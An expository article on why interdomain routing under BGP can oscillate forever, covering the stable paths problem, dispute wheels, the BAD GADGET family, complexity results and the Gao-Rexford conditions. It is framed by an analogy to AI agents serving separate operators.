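# Internet routing oscillations and the stability of interacting AI agents

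## How do independent networks choose routes, and why compare them with AI agents?

The internet consists of many separately run networks that carry traffic for one another. Their operators include access providers, universities, banks and video companies. Each network is called an autonomous system (AS), which *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) defines as a set of routers under a single technical administration. The global routing table contained 83,739 of them on 8 May 2025, according to *A day in the life of BGP* (2025) by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Few pairs of networks are directly linked, so traffic usually crosses several. Neighbouring networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which destinations they can reach, and through which networks.

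BGP has no central planner. Each operator decides which routes its own network will use and which to offer its neighbours, and the paths that traffic takes across the world result from these separate decisions. The decisions are usually compatible, but some combinations of sensible decisions can leave networks switching routes forever, even though no cable has failed and no operator has changed a setting. Companies have now begun to deploy AI agents that deal with other companies' agents in a somewhat similar arrangement, so this routing problem from the 1990s has become interesting again.

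### How a route spreads

A destination in BGP is a block of addresses called a prefix. The table APNIC examined held about a million prefixes of the older address type (IPv4) and 221,004 of the newer one (IPv6). A route pairs a prefix with a description of the path to it. The most important item in that description is the AS path, the list of networks the announcement has passed through. The average AS path in APNIC's IPv4 data had 3.8 entries.

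Four networks are enough to show the mechanism. D belongs to a video company and contains the destination addresses. D pays A, a regional provider, to connect it to the rest of the internet, and A in turn pays B, a national carrier. B and D also exchange traffic over a direct cable without payment, an arrangement operators call peering. B also peers with C, a second national carrier.

D announces its block of addresses to A and B with the list (D). A adds its number to the front and sends B the route (A D). B now has two routes to those addresses, one over the direct cable and one through A. If B chooses the route through A and announces it onward, the list becomes (B A D).

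The list also prevents loops. If (B A D) arrives back at A, A's router finds A's number in the list and discards the route. When a route stops working, the network that announced it sends either a withdrawal or a new announcement for the same block, which replaces the old one. The BGP standard also assumes that a network announces only routes it uses. Much of what follows relies on this rule, because it means that B's choice of route determines which routes C can choose from.

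### Import, ranking and export

A router applies its operator's routing policy in three steps between receiving a route and passing it on. First, it applies import policy, dropping the routes the operator does not want and labelling the rest. It then ranks the remaining routes and picks one per destination. Finally, export policy determines which neighbours receive the chosen route. *BGP routing policies in ISP networks* (Caesar and Rexford) describes these steps from the operator's side. The draft revision of the standard, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps these steps and adds explicit definitions of import and export policy.

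The router first chooses the route with the highest local preference, a number the operator sets. It compares the lengths of the routes' AS paths only if they tie on local preference, and a series of further tie-breaks follows. An operator can therefore make the router choose a long route over a short one by giving the long route a higher local preference.

The usual reason is money. A carrier earns revenue on traffic that it sends through a paying customer, pays for traffic that it sends through its own provider, and does neither with a peer. Caesar and Rexford give an example of the resulting scheme: local preferences of 90 to 99 for routes from customers, 80 to 89 for peers, 70 to 79 for providers. Applied to the four networks, it produces this:

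| Network | Routes on offer | Local preference | Route in use | Passed on to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (D), from its customer D | 90 | (D) | B |
| B | (A D), from its customer A | 90 | (A D) | C, and A, which discards it |
| B | (D), from its peer D | 80 | not in use | nobody |
| C | (B A D), from its peer B | 80 | (B A D) | C's own customers |

B sends the traffic through A, even though it has a direct cable to D, because A pays B. Payment also determines which routes B offers to other networks. B offers C the route through A because A pays B to carry its traffic. B would not offer C the direct route, because it would then carry traffic between C and D without either of them paying for it.

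Now suppose that someone cuts the cable between A and D. A withdraws (A D), and B falls back on its direct cable to D. But B's export policy does not let it offer that route to a peer, so B sends C a withdrawal. C loses its only route to D, even though its operator has changed nothing and the cables from C to B and from B to D still work.

*A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg) asked network operators about this ranking in autumn 2011. Of 97 respondents, 77 said they always give customer routes a higher local preference than routes from peers or providers, and 16 said they do not. One explained that customer routes come first "because they pay us". The sample leans towards larger carriers, so it is a rough guide, and the practice may have weakened since. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) found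 that some networks now give the same local preference to neighbours with different commercial ties, and that those ties influence route selection less than they did in 2003. Peering has also grown, from 13% of the known links between networks in 1998 to 69% in 2023.

Operators mostly keep their policies private, because a ranking of routes reveals who pays whom. Kastanakis and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements often cover these policies. BGP makes the secrecy easy to maintain. With one narrow exception, a router must not send local preference values to another autonomous system, and Rekhter and colleagues treat how an operator computes them as "a local matter". C's operator can see the path (B A D), but nothing in BGP reveals that B has a shorter path or why B doesn't choose it. When something goes wrong outside an operator's own network, fixing it often means telephoning other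 operators or experimenting.

### Settling and failing to settle

A little vocabulary from game theory helps here. A participant's best response is the option it ranks highest, given the current choices of all the others. A stable state is a combination of choices in which everyone is already playing a best response, so that nobody has a reason to move. In symbols, if *c*ᵢ is the choice of participant *i* and *BR*ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ) is its best response to everyone else's choices, the state is stable when

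*c*ᵢ = *BR*ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ) for every *i*.

In routing, the options in that formula are the routes that a network's neighbours currently use and are willing to share, each extended by one step. The table above shows a stable state, which *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) describes as an equilibrium in which each network has the best route available to it locally. This is not an optimum for the system as a whole, which would be a much stronger condition.

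In real networks, routers act at different moments rather than in turns, messages take different times to arrive, and routers use information of different ages. This is called asynchrony, and it can determine where a system ends up, or whether it settles at all.

A small change to the example shows how. The cable between A and D has become congested, so A's operator gives routes from B a local preference of 95, above the 90 for A's direct route. B still ranks the route through A above its direct cable, so each network now prefers to reach D through the other. After a power cut at D, both pick up their direct routes and announce them to each other at the same instant. Each receives a route that it ranks higher and switches to it. A now sends traffic for D to B while B sends it to A, and none of it arrives. B announces its new route, (B A D), but A discards it because it contains A's number.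 A now uses a route learned from its provider, so it withdraws the route it had announced to B. Both are left with only their direct cables, so they return to them and announce them again, and the cycle repeats. C gains and loses its route in every cycle.

This continues as long as A and B switch at exactly the same time, which is unlikely to last long in practice. If B switches slightly before A, B's new announcement reaches A before A has switched. A then has no alternative route, and the system settles with B going through A. If A switches first, the system settles with A going through B, and C has no route. The system therefore has two stable states, and chance differences in timing determine which one it reaches.

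A transient oscillation is switching that eventually stops by itself. A persistent oscillation is switching that continues forever, even though nothing outside the system changes. Engineers call a set of policies safe only if the system settles under every order and timing of updates. The altered example fails that standard, even though it has two states it could settle into.

Both kinds of oscillation differ from ordinary churn, in which routes change because links fail or operators shift traffic from one provider to another. Each such change sets off update messages. In a single uneventful day, APNIC's observation point received 722,489 updates about IPv4 blocks, although about 80% of the blocks had no updates. A route may therefore change repeatedly because an operator keeps changing it, not because it is oscillating.

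In runaway escalation, by contrast, some quantity grows without limit, so the system never returns to an earlier state. If two sellers' pricing programs each set a price 10% above the other's latest price, both prices climb forever. Route choices can't escalate this way, because a network picks from a finite list of routes. In routing papers, "diverges" means only that a system fails to settle, though a mathematician would more naturally take it to mean that some quantity grows without limit.

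BGP does not always settle on stable routes, although until the mid-1990s engineers widely believed it would, whatever rankings the operators chose. In *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing*, Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin (1996) showed that three networks will keep switching routes forever if each ranks a neighbour's direct route above its own, regardless of how fast their messages travel or which routes they start with. They reproduced the cycle in a laboratory with publicly available BGP software, but knew of no case on the live internet. Later work traced such failures to a ring of conflicting preferences called a dispute wheel.

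### Agents with separate operators

An AI agent here means a software system that repeatedly observes, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Most current ones are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the core of such an agent as a loop of planning, acting with whatever tools are available and observing the outcome. This repetition makes agents comparable to routers, because a program that answers one question and stops cannot oscillate.

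Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents. Several organisations may put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. BGP sits somewhere between the last two cases. All networks accept the same message format and loop check, but each keeps control of its own preferences. Agents that share a communication protocol but serve different companies are in much the same position.

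*Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (Pereira, Sherry and Thaker, 2026) combines the two subjects by putting a language-model agent in charge of each organisation's machine in simulated networks. Each agent received a short statement of its organisation's aims, could exchange messages only with its immediate neighbours, and could not see the whole network. One carrier's agent was told to maximise revenue and give customers reliable service, which is roughly what most carriers want from their routing policies. In a scenario modelled on a real theft in 2022, a small hosting company falsely announced that it could reach some of Amazon's addresses, and the agents had to decide whether to accept the claim. An agent running on GPT 5.5 refused to install the route or pass it on, while agents running on Qwen 2.5, a smaller open model, accepted it. An operator would otherwise write such import and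 export decisions into a router's configuration.

AI agents can resemble these networks even when they don't handle routes. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent picks a supplier each morning by price and delivery time, while the suppliers' own agents adjust both according to the orders they receive. Each agent serves its own operator's aims, which are private, like routing policies, because they reveal costs and contracts. Each decides locally, from the offers and messages that reach it, and nobody has authority over all of them. Each agent's options also depend on what the others have just chosen, as C's route to D depended on B's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a feedback loop, in which an agent's actions change the environment and the behaviour of other agents, and those changes affect what the first agent does next. Such a loop can make a disturbance smaller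 or larger.

Under those conditions, three networks with reasonable policies cycled through routes forever. The conditions are fairly general and don't depend on cables or addresses. But the BGP standard requires a router to score each route by a fixed function that ignores the other available routes, whereas an agent can negotiate, remember past interactions and change its approach. The question is whether agents run by separate operators can also switch endlessly while each does exactly what its operator asked, and whether the rules that keep routing stable would keep the agents stable too.

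## What makes a set of routing policies cycle forever?

Networks A and B in the earlier example keep switching only while they switch at the same time. A ring of three networks can have preferences that allow no stable state, so it keeps switching whatever the timing. To distinguish these two cases without simulating every order of events, Griffin and colleagues reduced BGP to a small formal problem that researchers still use.

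### The stable paths problem

BGP picks routes to each block of addresses separately, so the problem has a single destination. It has these parts:

- The graph is *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is an autonomous system, and each edge in *E* joins two neighbours. Node 0, called the origin, contains the destination.
- Every other node *u* has a set *P*ᵤ of permitted paths, which run from *u* to 0 without visiting any node twice. The set always includes the empty path *ε*, which means that *u* has no route.
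- Every such node also has a ranking function *λ*ᵤ, which gives each permitted path a whole number. The node prefers paths with higher numbers. The empty path gets 0 and every other path gets more. Two paths may tie only if they begin with the same next node.

The path (1 2 0) starts at node 1, passes through node 2 and ends at the origin. Node 1 can have this path on its list only if node 2's export policy allows node 2 to offer (2 0) to node 1, and node 1's import policy allows node 1 to accept it. The permitted paths therefore already reflect the import and export policies of every network along the way. The model leaves out the routers inside each network and allows only one link between any two networks.

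A path assignment *π* gives each node *u* one permitted path *π*(*u*), with *π*(0) = (0). Under that assignment, *u* can choose among its neighbours' paths, each extended by one step, as long as the result is on its list:

choices(*π*, *u*) = { (*u* *v*)*π*(*v*) : *v* is a neighbour of *u* } ∩ *P*ᵤ

The assignment is stable at *u* if *π*(*u*) is the highest-ranked path in this set, or *ε* if the set is empty. A solution is an assignment that is stable at every node. This is the earlier best-response condition, with paths as the choices. *Routing Regardless of Network Stability* (2012) points out that a solution need not give every node a route. A node is stable without one if its neighbours offer it no acceptable path.

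### A simplified BGP

A solution is a static object, and the definition doesn't explain how a network would find one. For that, Griffin and colleagues defined the Simple Path Vector Protocol (SPVP), a stripped-down BGP in which every message is just a path. Each node remembers the path it currently uses and the latest path it has processed from each neighbour. Messages wait in a queue on each link. None get lost, and they stay in order. When a node takes a message from a queue, it does the following:

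1. It replaces the stored path for that neighbour with the new one.
2. It works out its highest-ranked permitted path from everything it has stored.
3. If this differs from the path in use, it switches and sends the new path to all its neighbours.

The network has settled once every message queue is empty. Griffin and colleagues prove that the paths in use then form a solution. So if a problem has no solution, the queues can never all be empty at once, and the nodes exchange messages forever. A node in this model always takes the highest-ranked path available, so its operator can change its behaviour only by changing how it ranks paths.

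The model's only timing requirement is that a node eventually processes every message sent to it. Messages may take any amount of time, and safe policies are those that settle regardless. In *How Stable is Stable in Interdomain Routing*, Cittadini, Di Battista and Rimondini (2008) constructed a network of four nodes and an origin that always settles if a node reads all its neighbours' routes at once, but can cycle forever if it reads them one at a time. A simulation that restricts timing more than the real network does can therefore miss a cycle.

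### A ring of three

The best-known problem without a solution is BAD GADGET. Griffin and colleagues drew it with four nodes besides the origin, but the lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Stable Paths Problem* use a version with three. Each node has a direct link to the origin but prefers to go through the next node in the ring:

| Node | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
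| 1 | (1 2 0) | (1 0) |
| 2 | (2 3 0) | (2 0) |
| 3 | (3 1 0) | (3 0) |

The only other path each node permits is the empty one, so node 1 will go through node 2 only if node 2 uses its own direct link.

Suppose that node 1 currently goes through node 2, while nodes 2 and 3 use their direct links. One full round looks like this:

| Step | Change | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting state | (1 2 0) | (2 0) | (3 0) |
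| 1 | 2 switches to the route through 3 | (1 2 0) | (2 3 0) | (3 0) |
| 2 | 1 loses the route through 2 and goes direct | (1 0) | (2 3 0) | (3 0) |
| 3 | 3 switches to the route through 1 | (1 0) | (2 3 0) | (3 1 0) |
| 4 | 2 loses the route through 3 and goes direct | (1 0) | (2 0) | (3 1 0) |
| 5 | 1 switches to the route through 2 | (1 2 0) | (2 0) | (3 1 0) |
| 6 | 3 loses the route through 1 and goes direct | (1 2 0) | (2 0) | (3 0) |

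Step 6 is the starting state again. If messages arrive promptly, exactly one node has a reason to change in each row, so the order of changes is fixed. The table omits only two combinations, all three nodes going direct and all three going through their neighbours, and in both of these every node has a reason to change. If one or two nodes change first, the network joins the cycle in the table. If all three always change together, it alternates between these two combinations.

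No timing of updates would make the ring settle, because it has no stable state. To prove this, suppose it had one. Every node would have a route, since the direct links always work, and node 1 would use either (1 0) or (1 2 0).

If node 1 uses (1 0), node 3's first choice, (3 1 0), is available, so node 3 must be using it. Then (2 3 0) isn't available to node 2, so node 2 uses (2 0). But that makes (1 2 0) available to node 1, which prefers it to (1 0), so the state is not stable.

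If node 1 uses (1 2 0), node 2 must be using (2 0). Node 3 can't have (3 1 0), so it uses (3 0). But that makes (2 3 0) available to node 2, which prefers it to (2 0). This state isn't stable either, and there are no other cases.

In *Neighbor-Specific BGP*, Wang, Schapira and Rexford (2009) trace the cycle to the BGP rule that a router offers its neighbours only the route it uses. At step 1, node 2 switches to the route through node 3 and so stops offering its own direct route to node 1, even though the direct link still works. In their version, a node can't offer the new route instead, because it learned that route from one provider and its export policy forbids passing it to another.

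A network that never settles may still deliver traffic. In every row of the table, at least one node uses its direct link, so packets reach the origin, though their paths change. When all three nodes route through their neighbours, packets circle the ring until a node switches. For two broad classes of preferences, *Routing Regardless of Network Stability* proves that a protocol modelled on BGP can run so that every packet eventually arrives even if the network has no stable state, though packets may arrive slowly.

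### Odd and even rings

The ring fails because it has an odd number of nodes. Take a ring of *n* nodes with the same kind of preferences, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if node *i* uses its direct link and 0 if it goes through its neighbour. A node gets its first choice exactly when the next node goes direct, so a stable state requires

*x*ᵢ = 1 − *x*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i*,

where node *n* + 1 is node 1 again. Direct and indirect nodes must alternate. With an odd number of nodes, following the rule once round the ring gives *x*₁ = 1 − *x*₁, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. With an even number the alternation closes up, and it can start with either value, so the ring has exactly two stable states. In a ring of four, nodes 1 and 3 go direct in one of them and nodes 2 and 4 in the other.

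In graph theory, this pattern is known as the kernel problem. A kernel of a directed graph is a set of nodes with no arrows between them, where every node outside the set has an arrow to a node in it. If each node in the ring has an arrow to the neighbour it prefers to use, the nodes that use their direct paths in a stable state form a kernel. A directed graph with no odd cycle always has a kernel. *On the Stable Paths Problem* (2010) shows how to translate any kernel problem efficiently into a stable paths problem. It also defines a fractional version of the stable paths problem and proves that it always has a solution, but this is little help in BGP, where a router has to commit to one path.

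The smallest even ring, which Griffin and colleagues call DISAGREE, has two nodes. Node 1 prefers (1 2 0) to (1 0), and node 2 prefers (2 1 0) to (2 0). Networks A and B were an example.

Cittadini and colleagues prove that DISAGREE always settles if the nodes act strictly one at a time on current information. A and B cycled because they switched at the same instant, but messages that cross in transit have the same effect. Any routing system with two stable states has some timing that makes it cycle, as do many other groups of adaptive agents.

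Having two stable states causes trouble even when the network settles, because a temporary fault can move it permanently from one state to the other. Suppose node 1 reaches the origin through node 2, and node 2's link to the origin breaks. Node 1 falls back on (1 0), and node 2 adopts (2 1 0). When engineers repair the link, node 2 prefers the route it now has, so the network stays in its new state. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations*, argue that every network with several stable states has some set of links whose failure and repair moves it from one state to another, provided that it settles after each change. In their example, a customer's traffic moves to a backup provider when the main line fails, and stays there after the main line recovers. They also point out that a network can have several stable states when a router breaks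 ties between equally good routes by keeping whichever arrived first, a case that the stable paths problem can't express.

### Solutions that a network may not reach or keep

Griffin and colleagues used a family of four-node examples to show that a network with exactly one solution does not always reach it. The examples differ only in what nodes 3 and 4 will accept. In all of them, node 1 prefers (1 3 0) to (1 0) and node 2 prefers (2 1 0) to (2 0). The table lists the permitted paths for nodes 3 and 4, best first.

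| Example | Node 3 | Node 4 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD GADGET | (3 0) | (4 3 0), (4 2 0) | One solution, always reached |
| NAUGHTY GADGET | (3 4 2 0), (3 0) | (4 3 0), (4 2 0) | The same solution, but can cycle forever |
| BAD GADGET | (3 4 2 0), (3 0) | (4 2 0), (4 3 0) | No solution |
| BAD BACKUP | (3 4 2 0), (3 0) | (4 0), (4 2 0), (4 3 0) | One solution, until a link fails |

In GOOD GADGET, node 3 will use only its direct route, (3 0). Node 1 therefore uses (1 3 0), and node 4 uses (4 3 0). Because node 1 isn't using its direct link, (2 1 0) is unavailable, and node 2 falls back to (2 0).

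NAUGHTY GADGET adds a single path, (3 4 2 0), at the top of node 3's list. The old solution is still stable, because node 4 goes through node 3 and so can't offer node 3 the new path. But nodes 3 and 4 now form a small DISAGREE of their own, as each would rather go through the other. If node 4 goes through node 3, the network stops at the solution. If node 3 goes through node 4 instead, the following happens:

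1. Node 1 loses (1 3 0) and goes direct.
2. Node 2 switches to (2 1 0), so node 4 loses (4 2 0) and has no route.
3. Node 3 loses (3 4 2 0) and goes direct.
4. Node 1 returns to (1 3 0) and node 2 to (2 0).

Nodes 3 and 4 are now back where they started. The outcome depends on which announcement node 4 processes first. If it is node 3's, node 4 takes (4 3 0) and the network can settle. If it is node 2's, node 4 takes (4 2 0) and offers it to node 3, which starts another round. The network can repeat this cycle any number of times before it stops, or never stop, so someone watching it couldn't tell a transient oscillation from a persistent one. *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, an earlier paper by Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong with a simpler timing model, counts 81 possible states for this network. Eleven of them can all lead to one another, so the network can move among those eleven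 forever.

BAD BACKUP is BAD GADGET with an added direct link from node 4 to the origin, which node 4 prefers to any other route. As long as that link works, node 4 never offers (4 2 0) to node 3, and the network settles with node 1 going through node 3 and every other node using its direct link to the origin. If the added link fails, the network becomes BAD GADGET and cycles forever, even though no operator has changed a policy and every node still has a physical connection to the origin. BAD BACKUP is therefore not robust, which Griffin and colleagues define as being safe and staying safe whichever links fail.

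### The dispute wheel

All the troublesome examples contain a ring of nodes that would each rather rely on the next. Griffin and colleagues made this precise with the dispute wheel. A dispute wheel of size *k* consists of

- pivot nodes *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ₋₁,
- a spoke path *Q*ᵢ for each pivot, which runs from *u*ᵢ to the origin, and
- a rim path *R*ᵢ for each pivot, which runs from *u*ᵢ to the next pivot, *u*ᵢ₊₁.

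The pivot after *u*ₖ₋₁ is *u*₀. Each pivot must permit both its own spoke *Q*ᵢ and the longer path *R*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ₊₁, which follows the rim to the next pivot and then takes that pivot's spoke. And each pivot must rank the longer path at least as high:

*λ*(*Q*ᵢ) ≤ *λ*(*R*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ₊₁), using the ranking function of *u*ᵢ.

A wheel has at least two pivots, since no permitted path visits a node twice. The three-node BAD GADGET is a dispute wheel of size three. If each node gives its second choice rank 1 and its first choice rank 2, the parts are these:

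| Pivot *u*ᵢ | Spoke *Q*ᵢ | Rim *R*ᵢ | Rim, then next spoke | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 0) | (1 2) | (1 2 0) | 1 ≤ 2 |
| 2 | (2 0) | (2 3) | (2 3 0) | 1 ≤ 2 |
| 3 | (3 0) | (3 1) | (3 1 0) | 1 ≤ 2 |

Pivots need not be neighbours. In the four-node BAD GADGET, the pivots are nodes 1, 3 and 2, and the rim path from 3 to 2 runs through node 4, which only relays the route. On the internet, such a path could cross several networks whose operators might not know of any dispute. DISAGREE has a wheel of size two, and NAUGHTY GADGET has two wheels, one formed by nodes 3 and 4 and the other the same as in BAD GADGET.

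The definition of a dispute wheel refers only to how nodes rank routes, not to time, so one can find a dispute wheel in the policies before the network sends any messages. This definition improved on the method of Varadhan and colleagues, which traced what each node does as the nodes of a ring update in turn.

### What the absence of a wheel guarantees

In their main theorem, Griffin and colleagues prove that every stable paths problem without a dispute wheel has exactly one solution. SPVP reaches that solution under every timing in which nodes eventually process their messages. The policies also remain safe after any set of links fails, although the solution may then be different.

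The proof uses the same argument several times. If one of these guarantees fails, some node must prefer a path through another node in the same position, which must prefer a path through a third, and so on. Because the network is finite, this chain eventually returns to an earlier node, and the resulting loop is a dispute wheel.

A procedure can show that a solution exists by building one outward from the origin. At each stage, some nodes already have fixed paths, and the procedure looks at the remaining nodes that have a permitted path straight into this fixed group. If one of them ranks that path above every other path it could still get, the procedure fixes that path and moves on. In GOOD GADGET, it fixes the path for node 3 first, then for nodes 1 and 4, and finally for node 2.

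If the procedure gets stuck, some unfixed node *u*₀ has a path *Q*₀ straight into the fixed group. The procedure did not fix *u*₀, so *u*₀ must prefer another path that is still available. That path follows some route *R*₀ through unfixed nodes to a node *u*₁, then goes straight into the fixed group along *Q*₁. For the same reason, *u*₁ prefers some path *R*₁*Q*₂ to *Q*₁. The chain continues this way, and when it repeats a node, it has formed a wheel.

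A problem with two solutions also contains a wheel. The solutions agree on some group of nodes around the origin. Some node *u*₀ outside this group has a path in the first solution that goes straight into it. In the second solution, *u*₀ could still use that path, because the nodes inside the group haven't changed. It uses another path instead, so it must rank that path at least as high. This second path passes through nodes outside the group until it reaches some *u*₁, which goes straight in. The same reasoning then applies to *u*₁ in the first solution, and alternating between the solutions like this ends in a wheel.

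The argument for SPVP is similar. If the network never settles, some nodes eventually stop changing their paths and others change forever. At least one of the nodes that keep changing, *u*₀, must repeatedly return to a path *Q*₀ that leads directly to a node that has stopped. From some point on, *Q*₀ is always available, so *u*₀ leaves it only for a path it prefers. The best path that *u*₀ keeps adopting must therefore lead through other changing nodes to some *u*₁ before it reaches one that has stopped. Repeating this step at *u*₁ again leads to a wheel.

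A link failure only removes paths, so any dispute wheel in the remaining network already existed before the failure.

The theorem is strong because it puts no condition on message delays and doesn't require operators to agree on a goal or prefer short paths. Ranking paths by length rules out wheels, as do some restrictions based on commercial ties, but the theorem also covers networks that follow neither.

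### Harmless wheels

The converse of the theorem is false. BAD BACKUP contains the same wheel as BAD GADGET, yet it always settles while all its links work. Its policies permit the spoke and rim paths, but node 4 never advertises the one that would start the oscillation.

Cittadini and colleagues call another example DI-SAFE-GREE. As in DISAGREE, nodes 2 and 3 each rank the route through the other first. But node 2 can also go through node 1, which always goes direct, and it ranks (2 1 0) above (2 0). Once node 1 has announced its route, node 2 never goes direct again, so node 3 can never use (3 2 0). Node 3 therefore goes direct, node 2 goes through it, and the routes stop changing. The procedure that builds a solution outward from the origin gets stuck here because it doesn't rule out (3 2 0). Cittadini and colleagues improved the procedure by making it discard paths ruled out by a better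 path that is permanently available. They also proved that it is enough to exclude a special subclass of dispute wheels.

But in both examples, the wheel is harmless only because a particular link works. If node 1 loses its link to the origin, nodes 2 and 3 are left with an ordinary DISAGREE. So an operator who wants policies that survive failures has reason to worry about a wheel even if the network has never cycled.

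### How hard it is to check

Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a stable state, given all the rankings, is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check by looking at each node's choices. But nobody knows a fast method that works for every network, and such a method would also make it possible to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

The proof uses the gadgets to represent logic, starting from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions such as "*x* is true" or "*y* is false". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one condition met.

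The construction includes a DISAGREE pair for each variable, with one node for "true" and one for "false". The pair has two stable states, and the node that goes direct gives the variable's value. Each clause has a node that can reach the origin only through a node for one of its three conditions, and only if that node goes direct. Each clause node is attached to a copy of BAD GADGET, where one node in the ring prefers a route through the clause node to its own direct route. The ring settles if the assignment meets the clause, because that route then exists, and otherwise cycles forever. The network therefore has a stable state exactly when some assignment meets every clause.

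The DISAGREE pairs also show why trying every possibility is impractical in a large network, since *n* separate pairs have 2ⁿ stable states. Griffin and colleagues left open the separate question of how hard it is to decide whether a network is safe. Later work proved that a version of this problem, in which nodes act one at a time, is PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

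Looking for a dispute wheel is easier. Griffin and colleagues turn it into a search for a loop in a diagram whose points are the permitted paths. Some arrows join a path to its one-step extension at a neighbour. The others mark disputes, in which one node adopts a path it prefers and so forces a neighbour off a path that the neighbour prefers. In the three-node BAD GADGET, node 3 forces node 2 off (2 3 0) by adopting (3 1 0), node 2 forces node 1 off (1 2 0) by adopting (2 3 0), and node 1 forces node 3 off (3 1 0) by adopting (1 2 0), so the arrows form a loop. A network has a dispute wheel exactly when its diagram has a loop, and a computer can check for loops quickly once it has the lists of paths.

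Getting those lists is the harder part, because they can grow exponentially with the number of networks and depend on policies that operators keep private. A wheel can pass through networks whose operators have never dealt with one another, and each operator sees only its own preferences, which look reasonable.

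## Which restrictions on policy guarantee stability, and what do they cost?

Limiting what each operator may do can ensure that no dispute wheel forms, without anyone having to collect and check every operator's rankings. In *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, Gao and Rexford (2001) proposed limits that matched what carriers already did for commercial reasons. They saw three problems with using a central registry of policies instead. Operators might not publish their rankings or keep them up to date, checking the rankings is NP-complete, and policies that pass the check today could fail it after a link breaks or a policy changes.

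### Three rules

Engineers call these limits the Gao-Rexford conditions:

1. **Preference.** A network ranks every route from a customer above every route from a peer or provider.
2. **Export.** A network passes routes from peers and providers only to its customers. It may pass customer routes, and its own addresses, to anyone.
3. **Hierarchy.** No network is its own indirect provider. Following the links from customer to provider never leads back to the start.

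An operator may still rank its customer routes in any order among themselves, and likewise the routes from peers and providers. In the first example, a single breach of the preference rule made the cycle possible. A's operator ranked routes from B, its provider, above the direct route to D, its customer.

The guarantee depends on all three rules, because a network that breaks just one of them can cycle forever. BAD GADGET is an example. Its rankings don't specify who pays whom, and each of these ways of filling in the commercial ties breaks a single rule:

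| The origin is | Ties among nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| a customer of all three | All are peers | Preference, by all three |
| a customer of all three | 2 pays 1, and 3 pays both 1 and 2 | Preference, by node 3 alone |
| a customer of all three | 2 pays 1, 3 pays 2, and 1 pays 3 | Hierarchy |
| a provider of all three | All are peers | Export, by all three |

In the second row, nodes 1 and 2 follow every rule, but they still cycle because node 3 prefers a provider's route to a customer's. In the third row, no operator has broken a rule that it could check for itself.

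### Why no dispute wheel can form

Each link on a route towards the destination goes up to a provider, across to a peer or down to a customer. Under the export rule, once a route goes down, every later link also goes down. This is because a network advertises to its providers only routes that go through its own customers or end at itself, so after a link down to a customer, the route either ends or goes down again.

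Now suppose that a dispute wheel exists. Each pivot *u*ᵢ has a spoke *Q*ᵢ and ranks the route *R*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ₊₁ through the next pivot at least as high as *Q*ᵢ. In the first case, *R*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ₊₁ starts by going down for at least one pivot.

1. Every link on it then goes down, including those in *Q*ᵢ₊₁, so the next pivot's spoke is a customer route.
2. The next pivot ranks its own longer route at least as high as that spoke. Under the preference rule, only another customer route can rank that high, so this longer route also goes down all the way.
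3. Repeating the argument round the wheel shows that every rim path goes down. Joined together, the rims form a loop from provider to customer, which the hierarchy rule forbids.

Otherwise, no pivot's longer route starts by going down.

1. No spoke starts by going down either, because a customer spoke would rank above the longer route.
2. Each pivot therefore uses its spoke to offer a route from a peer or provider, which it may pass only to customers. The last link of the rim path leading to it must go up. The network at the lower end of that link now has a provider route, which it may also pass only to customers, so every link on the rim goes up.
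3. The rims again form a forbidden loop, this time from customer to provider.

The theorem of Griffin and colleagues guarantees that a network with no wheel has exactly one stable state and reaches it whatever the timing. This remains true when links fail, because removing a link can't break any of the three rules.

Gao and Rexford proved the result differently, by building the stable state in two sweeps. The first moves up the hierarchy from the destination and gives each network its best customer route, if it has one. The second moves down from the top and gives the remaining networks a route from a peer or provider.

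### What an operator can check alone

An operator can follow the preference and export rules without seeing anyone else's rankings. It needs to know only which of its neighbours pay it and which it pays. That information isn't enough to check the hierarchy rule, because a loop of contracts can pass through companies that have never dealt with each other.

Gao and Rexford expected the hierarchy to hold because a network usually buys from a larger one. A metropolitan network buys from a regional one, which buys from a national one, and a national carrier is very unlikely to become a metropolitan network's customer. A registry could confirm that the hierarchy holds by searching a list of each network's providers for loops. The search is fast, and in spring 2001 it would have covered about 11,500 networks and 30,000 links. The registry would not need to know how networks rank routes, but the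 list would reveal who pays whom.

If operators relax the preference rule, the network as a whole must meet a stricter condition. Gao and Rexford showed that routing stays stable when operators rank peer routes equal to customer routes, provided that the hierarchy still has no loops when each group of networks linked by peering is counted as a single network. In their example of what can go wrong, a carrier peers with its customer's customer. The smaller network prefers a short route through that peer to a longer one through its own customer, and three networks keep changing routes. The stricter condition may have been realistic in 2001, but it probably fails now that most known links are peering links, because it is broken whenever one network pays another in the same group.

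Even operators who intend to follow the rules can break them when their contracts change. Suppose a customer and its provider swap roles, which Gao and Rexford consider extremely unlikely. The system stays safe if the old provider changes its settings first. If the old customer does, each network briefly treats the other as a customer, and the two can form a DISAGREE.

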